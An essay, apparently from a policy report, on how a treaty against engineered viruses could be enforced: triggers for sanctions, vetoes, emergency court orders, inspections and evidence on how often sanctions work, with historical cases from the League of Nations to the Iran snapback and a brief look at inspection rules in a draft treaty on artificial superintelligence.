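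Italy stocked up before the sanctions began. According to League figures reproduced in the Manawatu Standard's *Sanctions Policy* (1936), 47 countries exported 26 percent more to Italy in November 1935 than a year earlier, but 22 percent less in December. By February, Italy's foreign trade had fallen to 55 percent, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a 1936 newspaper article that drew on a League return. In April the League's Secretariat reported that the sanctioning states had lost an average of 44 percent of their normal exports to Italy, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Effects of Sanctions* (1936).

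Britain's losses were much larger than the average. Hansard (1936), the record of British parliamentary debates, records a 92 percent fall in exports to Italy, from £6,181,000 in the seven months from December 1934 to £482,000 in the same months a year later. The trade minister, Walter Runciman, warned that sanctions did not explain all of this, because Italy had already been restricting imports and struggling to pay for them. Some of the lost business went to other countries. Austria, a League member that refused to take part, roughly doubled its exports to Italy in December and January. Germany, which had left the League, sold Italy about 50 percent more in December than a year before.

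The sanctions therefore hurt Italian trade within a few months but didn't stop the army. Italian troops defeated the main Ethiopian forces by the end of March 1936 and entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. Hitler had sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March, which gave Britain and France a more urgent problem than Ethiopia. Eden told the House of Commons on 18 June that there was "no utility" in continuing sanctions, according to *Abandoning Sanctions*, a newspaper report of the speech.

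At the League Assembly, South Africa's delegate, Charles te Water, asked whether members had ever made their duty to act depend on Ethiopia's ability to hold out. He argued that Italy's annexation of Ethiopia was what the League existed to prevent. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1936) expressed sympathy but said that only direct military action could by then remove the Italians. The League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions, although Italy had met none of its demands. Members had promised to start a penalty automatically, but no rule tied its end to the violator's conduct, so they could drop it once it became inconvenient.

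### Why the sanctions failed

Many historians have blamed the failure of the League's sanctions on the lack of an oil embargo. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia within a week. This is poor evidence, because it comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter and Mussolini was speaking to an ally two years after a victory. The League's experts estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in stock, and that the army in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had priority, the stocks would have supplied it for at least 23 months, and the war lasted seven.

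An embargo could still have hurt Italy's industry badly enough to change the government's mind. The experts thought it would become fully effective after three to three and a half months, but only if the United States limited its sales to the level before 1935. Ristuccia, who modelled Italian demand for crude oil, concluded in a working paper that an embargo by the League alone would have failed. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), covers fuel oil and the oil residues that Italian refineries needed, and finds that an embargo on these could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports at peacetime levels.

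That limited help was far from certain. American law did not allow President Roosevelt to impose an embargo, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold (Strang 2024, *Collective failure*). A coal embargo would have had a similar weakness. Ristuccia estimates that without supplies from League members, Italy would have lacked about 22 percent of the coal it needed over the eight months of sanctions, a shortage its industry could have survived as long as Germany kept delivering.

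Other historians put more weight on time. Baer (1973), in *Sanctions and Security*, points out that League members thought the limited sanctions had a fair chance of working over a longer period, but political events and Ethiopia's collapse upset the timetable. Strang estimates that the boycott would have needed about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Later events lend this view some support. In July 1937, a year after the sanctions ended, the official in charge of Italy's foreign exchange feared that its gold would run out by the end of the year, although the cost of the new empire was also draining it. The gradual approach of the 1921 resolutions made sense for a long war, but this war was short, and the delay gave Italy extra weeks to stockpile goods and win it.

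A third explanation is that Britain and France didn't want to defeat Italy. They hoped to keep Mussolini as an ally against Hitler, and in December 1935 their foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give Italy a large part of Ethiopia. In Strang's account, the British cabinet supported sanctions largely because voters did, but its main aim was to avoid war. This explains the choice of sanctions better than the technical arguments do, because Britain and France could have closed the Suez Canal without American help and decided not to.

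Mulder thinks the real mistake was failing to help Ethiopia defend itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that large-scale financial aid would transform Ethiopia's defence, but governments were unwilling to pay for it. If Mulder is right, a penalty on the aggressor needs to come with support for the victim, especially when the victim could lose within months. This is hard to apply to the virus treaty, because everyone is a potential victim and money may not protect them.

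The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to revive Article 16. Italy failed to block the finding of breach, which took only four days, so a better trigger would have saved little time. The greater loss came afterwards, when governments chose which goods to cut off. If League members had obeyed Article 16 to the letter, they would have stopped all trade with Italy at once, including oil. But American and German companies could still have supplied Italy, and no automatic rule among the members could have prevented that.

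### The Security Council's veto

The founders of the United Nations gave up automatic penalties. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and can order all UN members to cut economic relations with the state responsible. These orders are legally binding, unlike the League Council's recommendations. But they need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

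A member of the UN Security Council that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on proposals for a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by eleven members, that condemned its invasion of Ukraine. The League of Nations' procedure was stricter on this point, since Italy had a permanent seat on the League Council but could not stop fourteen other members from finding against it. In *Outlawry but with teeth*, the international lawyers James Crawford and Rowan Nicholson call the effectiveness of the UN system "asymmetric" in a footnote to Palchetti (2018).

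A single permanent member can also use its veto to prolong a penalty, because sanctions without an expiry date continue until the Council votes to lift them. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and in 1991 it made lifting the embargo depend on Iraq's disarmament. Russia and France later wanted to ease the sanctions, but the United States and Britain could block this. The general trade embargo ended only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown Iraq's government.

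A veto over lifting sanctions can weaken the incentive to comply. A government that gives up its weapons wants to know that the sanctions will stop, but an enemy with a veto may have reasons to continue them. Other Council members may foresee this and be more reluctant to vote for sanctions.

### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if all the parties to the trade agreement of the time accepted it, including the country that had lost. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced that agreement in 1995 and uses a rule called reverse consensus, under which members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. Adoption is practically certain because rejection would require the consent of the country that won.

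The same rule covers other steps. A complaining member can get a panel even if the accused objects. After the ruling, the loser has a reasonable time to change its law or policy. If it doesn't, and the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The winner gets permission unless every member objects.

The retaliation must match the harm the breach is doing to the winner. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set a limit. The United States, for example, complained in 2004 about European subsidies for Airbus, and in 2019 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of trade a year. So even without a veto, a determined defendant could delay the penalty for fifteen years. WTO law also lets the winner decide whether to retaliate and doesn't require other members to join in.

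Reverse consensus did not cover appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, so every WTO government had to agree to each new judge. The body had seven judges and needed three to hear a case. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

A country that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can again block the ruling by appealing. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and appeals stay pending indefinitely because the appeals body has no judges. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did the same in January 2023, a month after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and some other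 members agreed in 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States did not join.

The virus treaty could avoid this trap by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, or by making a panel's ruling final if nobody can hear an appeal within a fixed time. Its drafters would also need to check every other step for a similar gap. For instance, if the court's budget required unanimous approval, blocking the budget could close the court as effectively as blocking appointments.

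### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected that Russia or China might veto a new resolution.

Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the effect of the veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance by Iran. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned, a mechanism that became known as the snapback. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, but no member could veto their return.

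The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, mostly on the ground that the United States was no longer a participant. The Council took no action, and most governments ignored the American announcement that the sanctions were back. The drafters had ensured that no veto could block the penalty, but states could still dispute who was entitled to trigger it.

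France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Iran had long been enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. The option to restore the sanctions was due to expire in October, so the three governments could not wait much longer. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

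Russia and China called this invalid, arguing that the Europeans had lost the right to use the snapback because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not properly followed its dispute procedure. In October the two countries joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The Europeans and the United States regarded the restored sanctions as binding on everyone.

The snapback worked as its drafters intended at the voting stage, since Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed new sanctions, but it could not make them enforce the restored ones. These included restrictions on arms sales to Iran, which have little effect if large arms exporters refuse to recognise them. The trigger also left little room for compromise once the thirty days had begun. Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on 9 September to resume inspections, but declared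 the agreement void after the sanctions returned.

The table compares the League's practice with the three later systems.

| | League in 1935 | Security Council | WTO | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can accuse?** | Any member | Any UN member | A member that believes the breach harms its trade interests | A state taking part in the deal |
| **Who decides there is a breach?** | Each member for itself | The Council, by vote | A panel, then the Appellate Body | Nobody; the accuser's belief starts the clock |
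| **What happens if states disagree?** | Each acts as it chooses | No penalty | The ruling stands, unless the loser appeals to the empty Appellate Body | Sanctions return |
| **Main source of delay** | Choosing the goods to embargo | Negotiating a text that no permanent member will veto | Litigation | Thirty-day period |
| **Who can prolong the penalty?** | Each member for itself | Any permanent member | The winner, until a new ruling finds that the loser has complied | Any permanent member |

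### The cost of a false finding

An automatic penalty that nobody can stop is also dangerous when the accusation is wrong. Under the snapback, sanctions can return without a judge or inspector confirming the breach. That may be acceptable when inspectors have already documented the facts, as they had with Iran's enrichment. It would be riskier in the virus case, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

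False accusations can outnumber correct ones even when inspectors are usually right. Suppose the virus treaty has 190 members, two of which run forbidden programmes. Inspectors catch 90 percent of violators and wrongly accuse 5 percent of innocent states. On average, they will accuse 1.8 violators and 9.4 innocent states, so more than four-fifths of the accusations will be false. If a second, independent team with the same error rates checks every accusation, the averages fall to about 1.6 violators and 0.5 innocent states. Most of the remaining accusations are then correct, but the second check takes time and lets more violators escape.

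How certain we should be before penalising a state depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *B* the benefit of penalising a real violator, and *F* the harm of penalising an innocent state. A penalty is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the probability of guilt only has to be above 10 percent. Since an escaped virus could kill millions of people, this reasoning seems to favour acting on weak evidence.

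The calculation leaves out how states react to the rule. A government obeys partly to avoid punishment. If innocent states also face a high risk of sanctions, they have less to gain by complying and may refuse inspections or leave the treaty. Rivals would also have a reason to make false accusations. A low standard of proof can therefore weaken deterrence even though it catches more violators.

Iraq shows how long a mistaken suspicion can last. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, yet the trade embargo had continued until 2003. Iraq was partly responsible. It had concealed weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors, which gave other governments good reason to distrust its denials. But the Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, and it is very hard for a government to prove that it has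 no hidden weapons left.

The WTO can use a fairly automatic penalty because mistakes do little damage. Lawyers argue the case first, retaliation is limited to the harm caused by the violation, and a wrongly penalised exporter loses some sales. Sanctions strong enough to stop a weapons programme would do far more damage to ordinary people, some of it irreversible. The virus treaty could reduce this risk by starting with a modest automatic penalty, such as a ban on selling laboratory equipment to the accused, and requiring stronger proof for a general trade boycott. The disadvantage is that mild early sanctions can give a determined government time to prepare for harsher ones, as the League discovered in 1935.

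## Emergency measures before a ruling

Judges need time to decide a case carefully, and a virus could escape while they deliberate. In November 2019 The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Hearings on whether the accusation was true did not begin until January 2026. A late ruling can still help if the loser can return territory or pay for a damaged ship, but no government can undo the spread of a virus to other continents.

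The virus treaty's court could use an emergency measure to order the government to suspend the suspected experiments, admit inspectors and keep its samples where they are. It could also tell other members to stop shipping laboratory equipment to the site. The laboratory would have to preserve its notebooks and computer files, because a guilty government could otherwise destroy them before the ruling. Some of these orders are much easier to check than others. Customs officers can stop a shipment at the border, but only someone inside the building can tell whether the experiments have ended, so an order to suspend work is worth little without inspectors.

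### Interim orders from courts

The ICJ can issue temporary orders, called provisional measures, much faster than judgments. The Gambia got one in 73 days, and in 2022 the Court took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. In 1999 it took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom American officials had not told about his right to consular help, but Arizona executed him the day the order was issued.

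Lawyers had argued for decades about whether such orders were binding, partly because the English text of the Court's Statute does not clearly require states to obey them. In the LaGrand case in 2001, the Court held that they are binding. It reasoned that the orders are meant to protect the parties' rights until the final judgment, and could not do so if states were free to ignore them.

*The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) sets out the five-part test that the Court normally applies before it grants a measure. The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. The right the applicant wants to protect must be plausible, and the measure must be linked to that right. Refusing the measure must risk harm that a final judgment could not repair, and the risk must be real and imminent.

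Good evidence of a dangerous virus programme would probably satisfy the conditions about harm. Jurisdiction could be the greater obstacle, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if all the parties have consented. Only 74 states have accepted its general jurisdiction in advance (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, 2025), so the virus treaty would need its own clause sending disputes to a court. The Genocide Convention has such a clause. The Gambia was able to use it to sue over crimes in a distant country because each party owes all the others a duty to prevent genocide.

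Even then, the applicant might not get what it asked for. Saengkrai and Yüksel counted 252 separate measures that states had requested by the end of 2024. The Court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, refused 135, and made no decision on the other 12. Since 2001 it has granted fewer measures exactly as requested, perhaps because its orders are now legally binding. The drop is clearest in cases without fighting or a threat to life, so a virus case might do better than average.

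States obey these orders less often than final judgments. One researcher, quoted by Garay and colleagues, found full compliance with 80 percent of the Court's decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 percent from 1987 to 2004. For provisional measures since 2001, the figure is around half, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Some of the gap may reflect the kind of case in which states seek urgent orders. In February 2023, for example, the Court ordered Azerbaijan to end a blockade of 120,000 ethnic Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh. *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023) reported that nothing had changed 43 days later. That September, Azerbaijan took the region by force, and almost all of its Armenian inhabitants fled.

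Governments are much more willing to report to the Court, and have always sent the compliance reports it has requested. Myanmar filed twelve, totaling nearly 1,600 pages, although Garay and colleagues say that it largely ignored the order. Under a rule in force since February 2026, the Court must publish the reports it requests unless a party objects and the judges agree to keep them secret. Publication will help outsiders catch false claims, but a report written by the accused government is a poor substitute for an inspection.

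An order can have some effect even if the accused state ignores it. In January 2024, the Court ordered Israel to prevent genocide in Gaza and preserve evidence. *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* (Alexianu, 2024) pointed to a Dutch lawsuit over aircraft parts for Israel, in which campaigners could use the order to show that their government knew of possible crimes. Alexianu expected such pressure to work better on Israel, which depends on Western allies, than on Russia, which kept fighting after the Court issued an order against it. Garay and colleagues would go further and let any state take countermeasures against a country that defies the Court. This would give states legal cover to act, but would not oblige them to.

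The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a broader power that would suit the treaty on engineered viruses. Like the ICJ, it checks whether there appears to be jurisdiction and whether the matter is urgent. But it can act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to protect the parties' rights, and the UN convention on the law of the sea makes its orders binding. In 1999 it ordered Japan not to catch extra southern bluefin tuna for an experiment, although scientists disagreed about the state of the stock. The virus treaty could likewise let judges act to protect public health before the science is certain.

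In 2013 the Tribunal ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and its crew, and in 2019 to release three Ukrainian naval vessels and their 24 sailors. Russia stayed away from both hearings. It freed the people within about four months of each order, but kept the Greenpeace ship for more than eight months and the Ukrainian vessels for almost six. Delays that long might be tolerable for a ship, but they would defeat the purpose of an order to close a laboratory.

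Judges decide these requests on first impressions, so they sometimes stop conduct that they later find they have no power to judge. An arbitration panel cancelled the tuna order a year later for lack of jurisdiction. In 2024 the ICJ decided that it could not rule on Russia's use of force under the Genocide Convention. Its order to suspend the invasion has therefore arguably lapsed, as Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* explains. The invasion was still illegal under other rules.

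### Orders from the Security Council

Article 40 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council "call upon" the parties to a crisis to accept provisional measures before it makes recommendations or imposes sanctions. Such measures typically include a ceasefire, a withdrawal of troops or access for humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*. They are not supposed to prejudice anyone's legal position, but in practice they nearly always favour someone. A ceasefire, for instance, leaves an army holding what it has captured.

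The Security Council has often treated these measures as binding, even though the phrase "call upon" sounds optional. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of a legal textbook, gives several examples, including the Council's July 1948 order for a ceasefire in Jerusalem within 24 hours and its August 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait.

The closest precedent for the virus case is the Council's demand in July 2006 that Iran suspend its sensitive nuclear work. The Council didn't first have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. In December it imposed sanctions, citing Iran's failure to comply. The virus treaty could likewise attach its automatic penalty to defiance of the emergency order. Members would know within days whether the government had let the inspectors in, even if they argued for years about the purpose of an experiment.

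However, this approach depends on the Security Council issuing the first order. Iran had no veto, but any permanent member could block a similar demand about one of its own laboratories.

### Emergency powers in health law

The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, let the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an emergency without any government's permission. A government must tell WHO about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The director-general then consults the government. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and decides. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, and amendments to it took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. The amended text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council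 Decision* (2024).

The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. But the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that the amendments give WHO no new powers over governments. At either level, WHO can only recommend measures such as checks on travellers and cargo. It can offer to send experts to the site of an outbreak, but the government may refuse. If it does and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

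WHO therefore cannot close a laboratory, seize samples or force its way in. The rules also rely on governments to report on themselves. The 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when a government assesses the event, so a government that hides an accident in a secret laboratory can avoid triggering it. The virus treaty could borrow WHO's quick declarations, but it would need to add a right of entry and a penalty for refusing entry.

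### Challenge inspections in the AI draft

Under the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, a member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They hope their process is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before resorting to force.

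If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The host must also accept each inspector, so the technical body would keep lists of approved names ready. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

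An accuser who waited for the full explanation would get an inspection after about six days, plus however long the Council took to decide, for which the draft sets no deadline. The Council's consensus rule applies here too, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres or those of a friendly country. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no AI treaty can work without both countries. Each would also keep using its own intelligence services to look for violations, and these might find a hidden data centre but couldn't get inspectors into it.

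The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the vote, so a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. This rule is much better for catching a powerful violator, yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory inspection at home.

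The AI draft is stricter about chips that members have already declared. The technical body can pause a training run if the AI system starts to show worrying abilities. If the body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. An owner who obstructs the inspectors therefore loses the use of the chips. But the United States or China could veto these decisions too, and the shutdown rule can't be enforced on chips that nobody has found.

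### The cost of waiting

Emergency orders can harm innocent people as well as stop guilty ones. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a laboratory is doing forbidden work, and the court needs 24 months to reach a final ruling. If the laboratory is guilty, it has a 0.1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. A guilty laboratory would then have about a 2.4 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁴) of starting one before the ruling. Multiplying that by the 10 percent chance of guilt and the $10 trillion gives an expected loss from waiting of about $23.7 billion.

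Suppose that closing an innocent laboratory costs $20 million a month in lost work, or $480 million over 24 months. If there is a 90 percent chance that the laboratory is innocent, the expected cost of a wrongful suspension is about $430 million. The expected benefit of suspension is more than fifty times as large. On these figures, suspension would be worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt was above about 0.2 percent.

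That threshold is so low that a rumour could close a laboratory. It also applies only if the laboratory's work is fairly unimportant. If the laboratory were developing an urgently needed vaccine, each month of closure might cost $2 billion in avoidable illness. The expected cost of a wrongful suspension would then be $43.2 billion, more than the expected loss from waiting.

The court could also send inspectors. The table assumes they learn the truth within a month, after which a guilty laboratory closes and an innocent one carries on. Its figures are expected losses in billions of dollars.

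| | Ordinary laboratory | Laboratory developing an urgent vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| **Let it work until the ruling** | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| **Suspend it until the ruling** | 0.4 | 43.2 |
| **Suspend it for a month and inspect** | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| **Inspect for a month without suspending** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For an ordinary laboratory, the best choice is to suspend work and inspect at once. For the vaccine laboratory, it is better to keep the work going and inspect before deciding whether to suspend it. Inspectors make a large difference in both cases because they shorten the time the court has to act on a guess.

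These results assume that everyone obeys. If half the guilty governments ignored the court, about $12 billion of the expected loss would remain whichever order the court chose. Innocent governments would probably comply more often, so they would bear most of the cost of suspensions. Inspectors can also miss evidence, especially if the government has had several days to remove it.

### Keeping emergency orders temporary

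Critics often object that emergency powers outlast the emergency. The Security Council's "provisional" demand that Iran suspend its nuclear work stayed in force for nine years, until the 2015 deal. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, and the International Health Regulations limit them to about two years in total. But WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations more than ten years later.

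Iran had not complied and polio was still spreading, so neither example shows that officials simply clung to power. But an order that closes a laboratory for nine years without a finding of guilt is hard to distinguish from a punishment, and an innocent government would have good reason to leave a treaty that allowed it. The virus treaty could limit emergency powers to risks that are urgent in the sense Kohler proposed in The Regulatory Review, but that limit won't end an order once officials have issued it.

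An expiry date is a stronger check on an emergency order, provided that the order lapses unless members vote to renew it. The AI draft sets a thirty-day expiry for emergency changes to its limits, but none for a pause on a training run. The pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe to continue, so the developer has to wait for permission.

Drafters can also require more votes for later renewals. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but requires 60 percent for later extensions. In an international council, a similar rule would protect an innocent state from a narrow, hostile majority, but it would also help a guilty state with allies. If a council of fifteen needed twelve votes to renew an order, any four members could block renewal. The virus treaty could reduce this problem by counting only the days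 when inspectors have full access toward the order's time limit, so that a government couldn't keep them out and wait for the order to expire.

Judges should also be able to correct an order before it expires. Völkerrechtsblog quotes a rule that lets the ICJ revoke or modify its provisional measures at any time before the final judgment if the situation changes. In the virus case, a clean inspection report could automatically trigger a review of the order.

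Compensation would make innocent governments more willing to cooperate. Paying an ordinary laboratory $20 million for each month of wrongful closure would be cheap compared with the risk in the example. The money should come from a common fund, because a poor country might not dare to report a dangerous neighbour if it had to pay for a mistake. Accusers who act in bad faith could be an exception, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its Executive Council to consider charging them for the inspection. Money could not make up for a vaccine that arrived too late, which is another reason to inspect a laboratory working on one before closing it.

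## Trade and financial sanctions and how often they work

If a government ignores both an emergency order and the final ruling, the virus treaty's members have to penalize it or deprive it of what it needs to continue. Their main tools are economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel to change another country's behaviour. Estimates of the success rate across hundreds of past cases range from about 6 percent to more than half, mostly because researchers differ on what counts as a sanction and as a success. They agree more closely that small demands succeed more often than demands to give up power or territory.

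### What sanctions take away

An embargo bans trade with a country, either completely or in particular goods. An export ban withholds goods the country needs, while an import ban or a high tariff reduces what it earns abroad. An asset freeze stops a government, company or person from using money and property held in other countries. Members can also forbid their banks from dealing with the target's banks, which makes it hard for the target to pay even for goods it can still legally buy. Excluding the target's banks from shared payment networks has the same effect on a larger scale.

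Governments now rarely impose complete trade embargoes, the harshest of these measures. *Economic Sanctions*, a 2024 review by the economist Gabriel Felbermayr and three colleagues, found that they affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s but less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Sanctions of some kind affected about 12 percent of pairs in 2023, and around four-fifths of these involved no trade restrictions.

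Sanctions can work by changing a government's mind or by reducing what it is able to do. In the virus case, a general boycott would hurt the whole economy until the government decided that the laboratory was not worth the cost. A ban on selling it laboratory equipment would slow the programme whatever the government decided. Pape (1997) distinguishes the two in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. He uses "sanctions" only for pressure meant to change a decision, which he measures by lost national income. He calls attempts to weaken a rival's military "economic warfare" and measures them by lost military production. An equipment ban can succeed while causing much less suffering than a boycott, but it fails if the government can make the equipment itself or smuggle it in.

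### When a threat should deter

A threat should deter a government if the penalty it expects is larger than what it hopes to gain, that is, if *d* × *q* × *C* is greater than *G*. Here *d* is the chance that inspectors detect a breach, *q* is the chance that members then impose the penalty, *C* is the cost of the penalty to the government, and *G* is the government's gain from the breach.

Suppose a secret virus programme is worth $20 billion to a government, and full sanctions would cost it $60 billion. The table shows how the expected penalty changes with how the treaty is designed and how outsiders behave.

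| | Chance of detection | Chance of imposition | Cost of sanctions | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members vote on each penalty** | 50% | 50% | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| **The penalty is automatic** | 50% | 90% | $60 billion | $27 billion |
| **Automatic, but the programme is well hidden** | 20% | 90% | $60 billion | $10.8 billion |
| **Automatic, but non-members replace half the lost trade** | 50% | 90% | $30 billion | $13.5 billion |

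Only the figure in the second row exceeds $20 billion, because the penalty there is automatic. Poor inspections or a few partners willing to keep trading can cancel that effect.

The effect of sanctions depends on how much they hurt the people who make the decisions, and rulers can often pass the losses on to others. Pape cites Rhodesia, where black incomes fell while white living standards rose under the sanctions imposed on the white minority government from 1965. A government that believes a weapon keeps it in power may also accept almost any loss of trade.

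Once sanctions have begun, the government knows that members will act, so it compares the cost of complying with the cost of the sanctions it would escape. Suppose closing the laboratory would cost $20 billion and the remaining sanctions would cost $60 billion. The government should comply if it trusts the members to lift the sanctions. If it thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that they will, complying would save it an average of $18 billion in sanctions, less than the cost of closing the laboratory, so it does better to hold out. Iraq faced this problem because a veto could block the lifting of its embargo.

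### One case list and two success rates

The best-known evidence comes from a project that started in 1982 at what is now the Peterson Institute, a research centre in Washington. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) wrote histories of 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and split some by goal or period, giving 204 attempts. They scored each attempt from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an attempt as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

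By this rule, 70 of the 204 attempts succeeded, or 34 percent. The threshold is fairly low, because a score of 9 can mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the sanctioning country only partly achieved. Sanctions also did not have to work alone, and many accompanied military force.

Pape rechecked the project's 1990 edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if nothing else explained the concession better. Of the other 35 cases, he judged that force had settled 18, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were ordinary commercial disputes, and that three were unclear.

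Most of the five successes Pape found were small matters. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed to keep three murderers in prison. Nepal gave up buying weapons from China after India partly closed the border. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs. Pape counted 85 cases after removing duplicates and those he did not consider sanctions, which gives a success rate of 6 percent.

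Pape's stricter rule also depends on judgement. He attributes Britain and France's retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, whereas many historians stress American financial pressure on the pound. He also disputes that sanctions produced the League of Nations' early successes against Yugoslavia and Greece, which Mulder credits to the threat of a blockade. Pape thinks Yugoslavia feared an Italian attack, and he says the League's Council had rejected economic sanctions against Greece in favour of a show of naval force. A blockade uses warships to stop trade, so historians can reasonably classify it as either an economic sanction or military force.

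Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the project's authors, answered Pape in the journal *International Security*, and he replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin then asked whether the two sides of the debate were talking about different things. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, often alongside other pressure, while Pape asks whether they can achieve political goals without force. A coalition with no army of its own needs an answer to Pape's question, although its members would still have armies.

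Baldwin had earlier proposed a more generous standard, which counts a sanction as a partial success if it harms a country that refuses to comply. Pape objects that no sanction could ever fail by this standard. A sanction that did not change the violator's mind may still have deterred others, but neither standard measures this.

### Threats that end the dispute

A government that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in before they start. Drezner (2003) therefore concluded in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful cases should end at the threat stage. If so, researchers who study only imposed sanctions are looking mainly at the most stubborn governments.

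Imagine that members threaten 100 governments with sanctions and 50 comply at once. They sanction the other 50, and 10 of those comply. Someone who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a 20 percent success rate, but the policy as a whole worked 60 percent of the time.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. If success means that the target gave in at least partly, 27 percent of all cases succeeded. The figure rises to 41 percent if negotiated settlements also count, and to 56 percent after excluding cases that were still running or had no clear outcome. The same data can therefore support a claim that sanctions usually fail or that they usually work.

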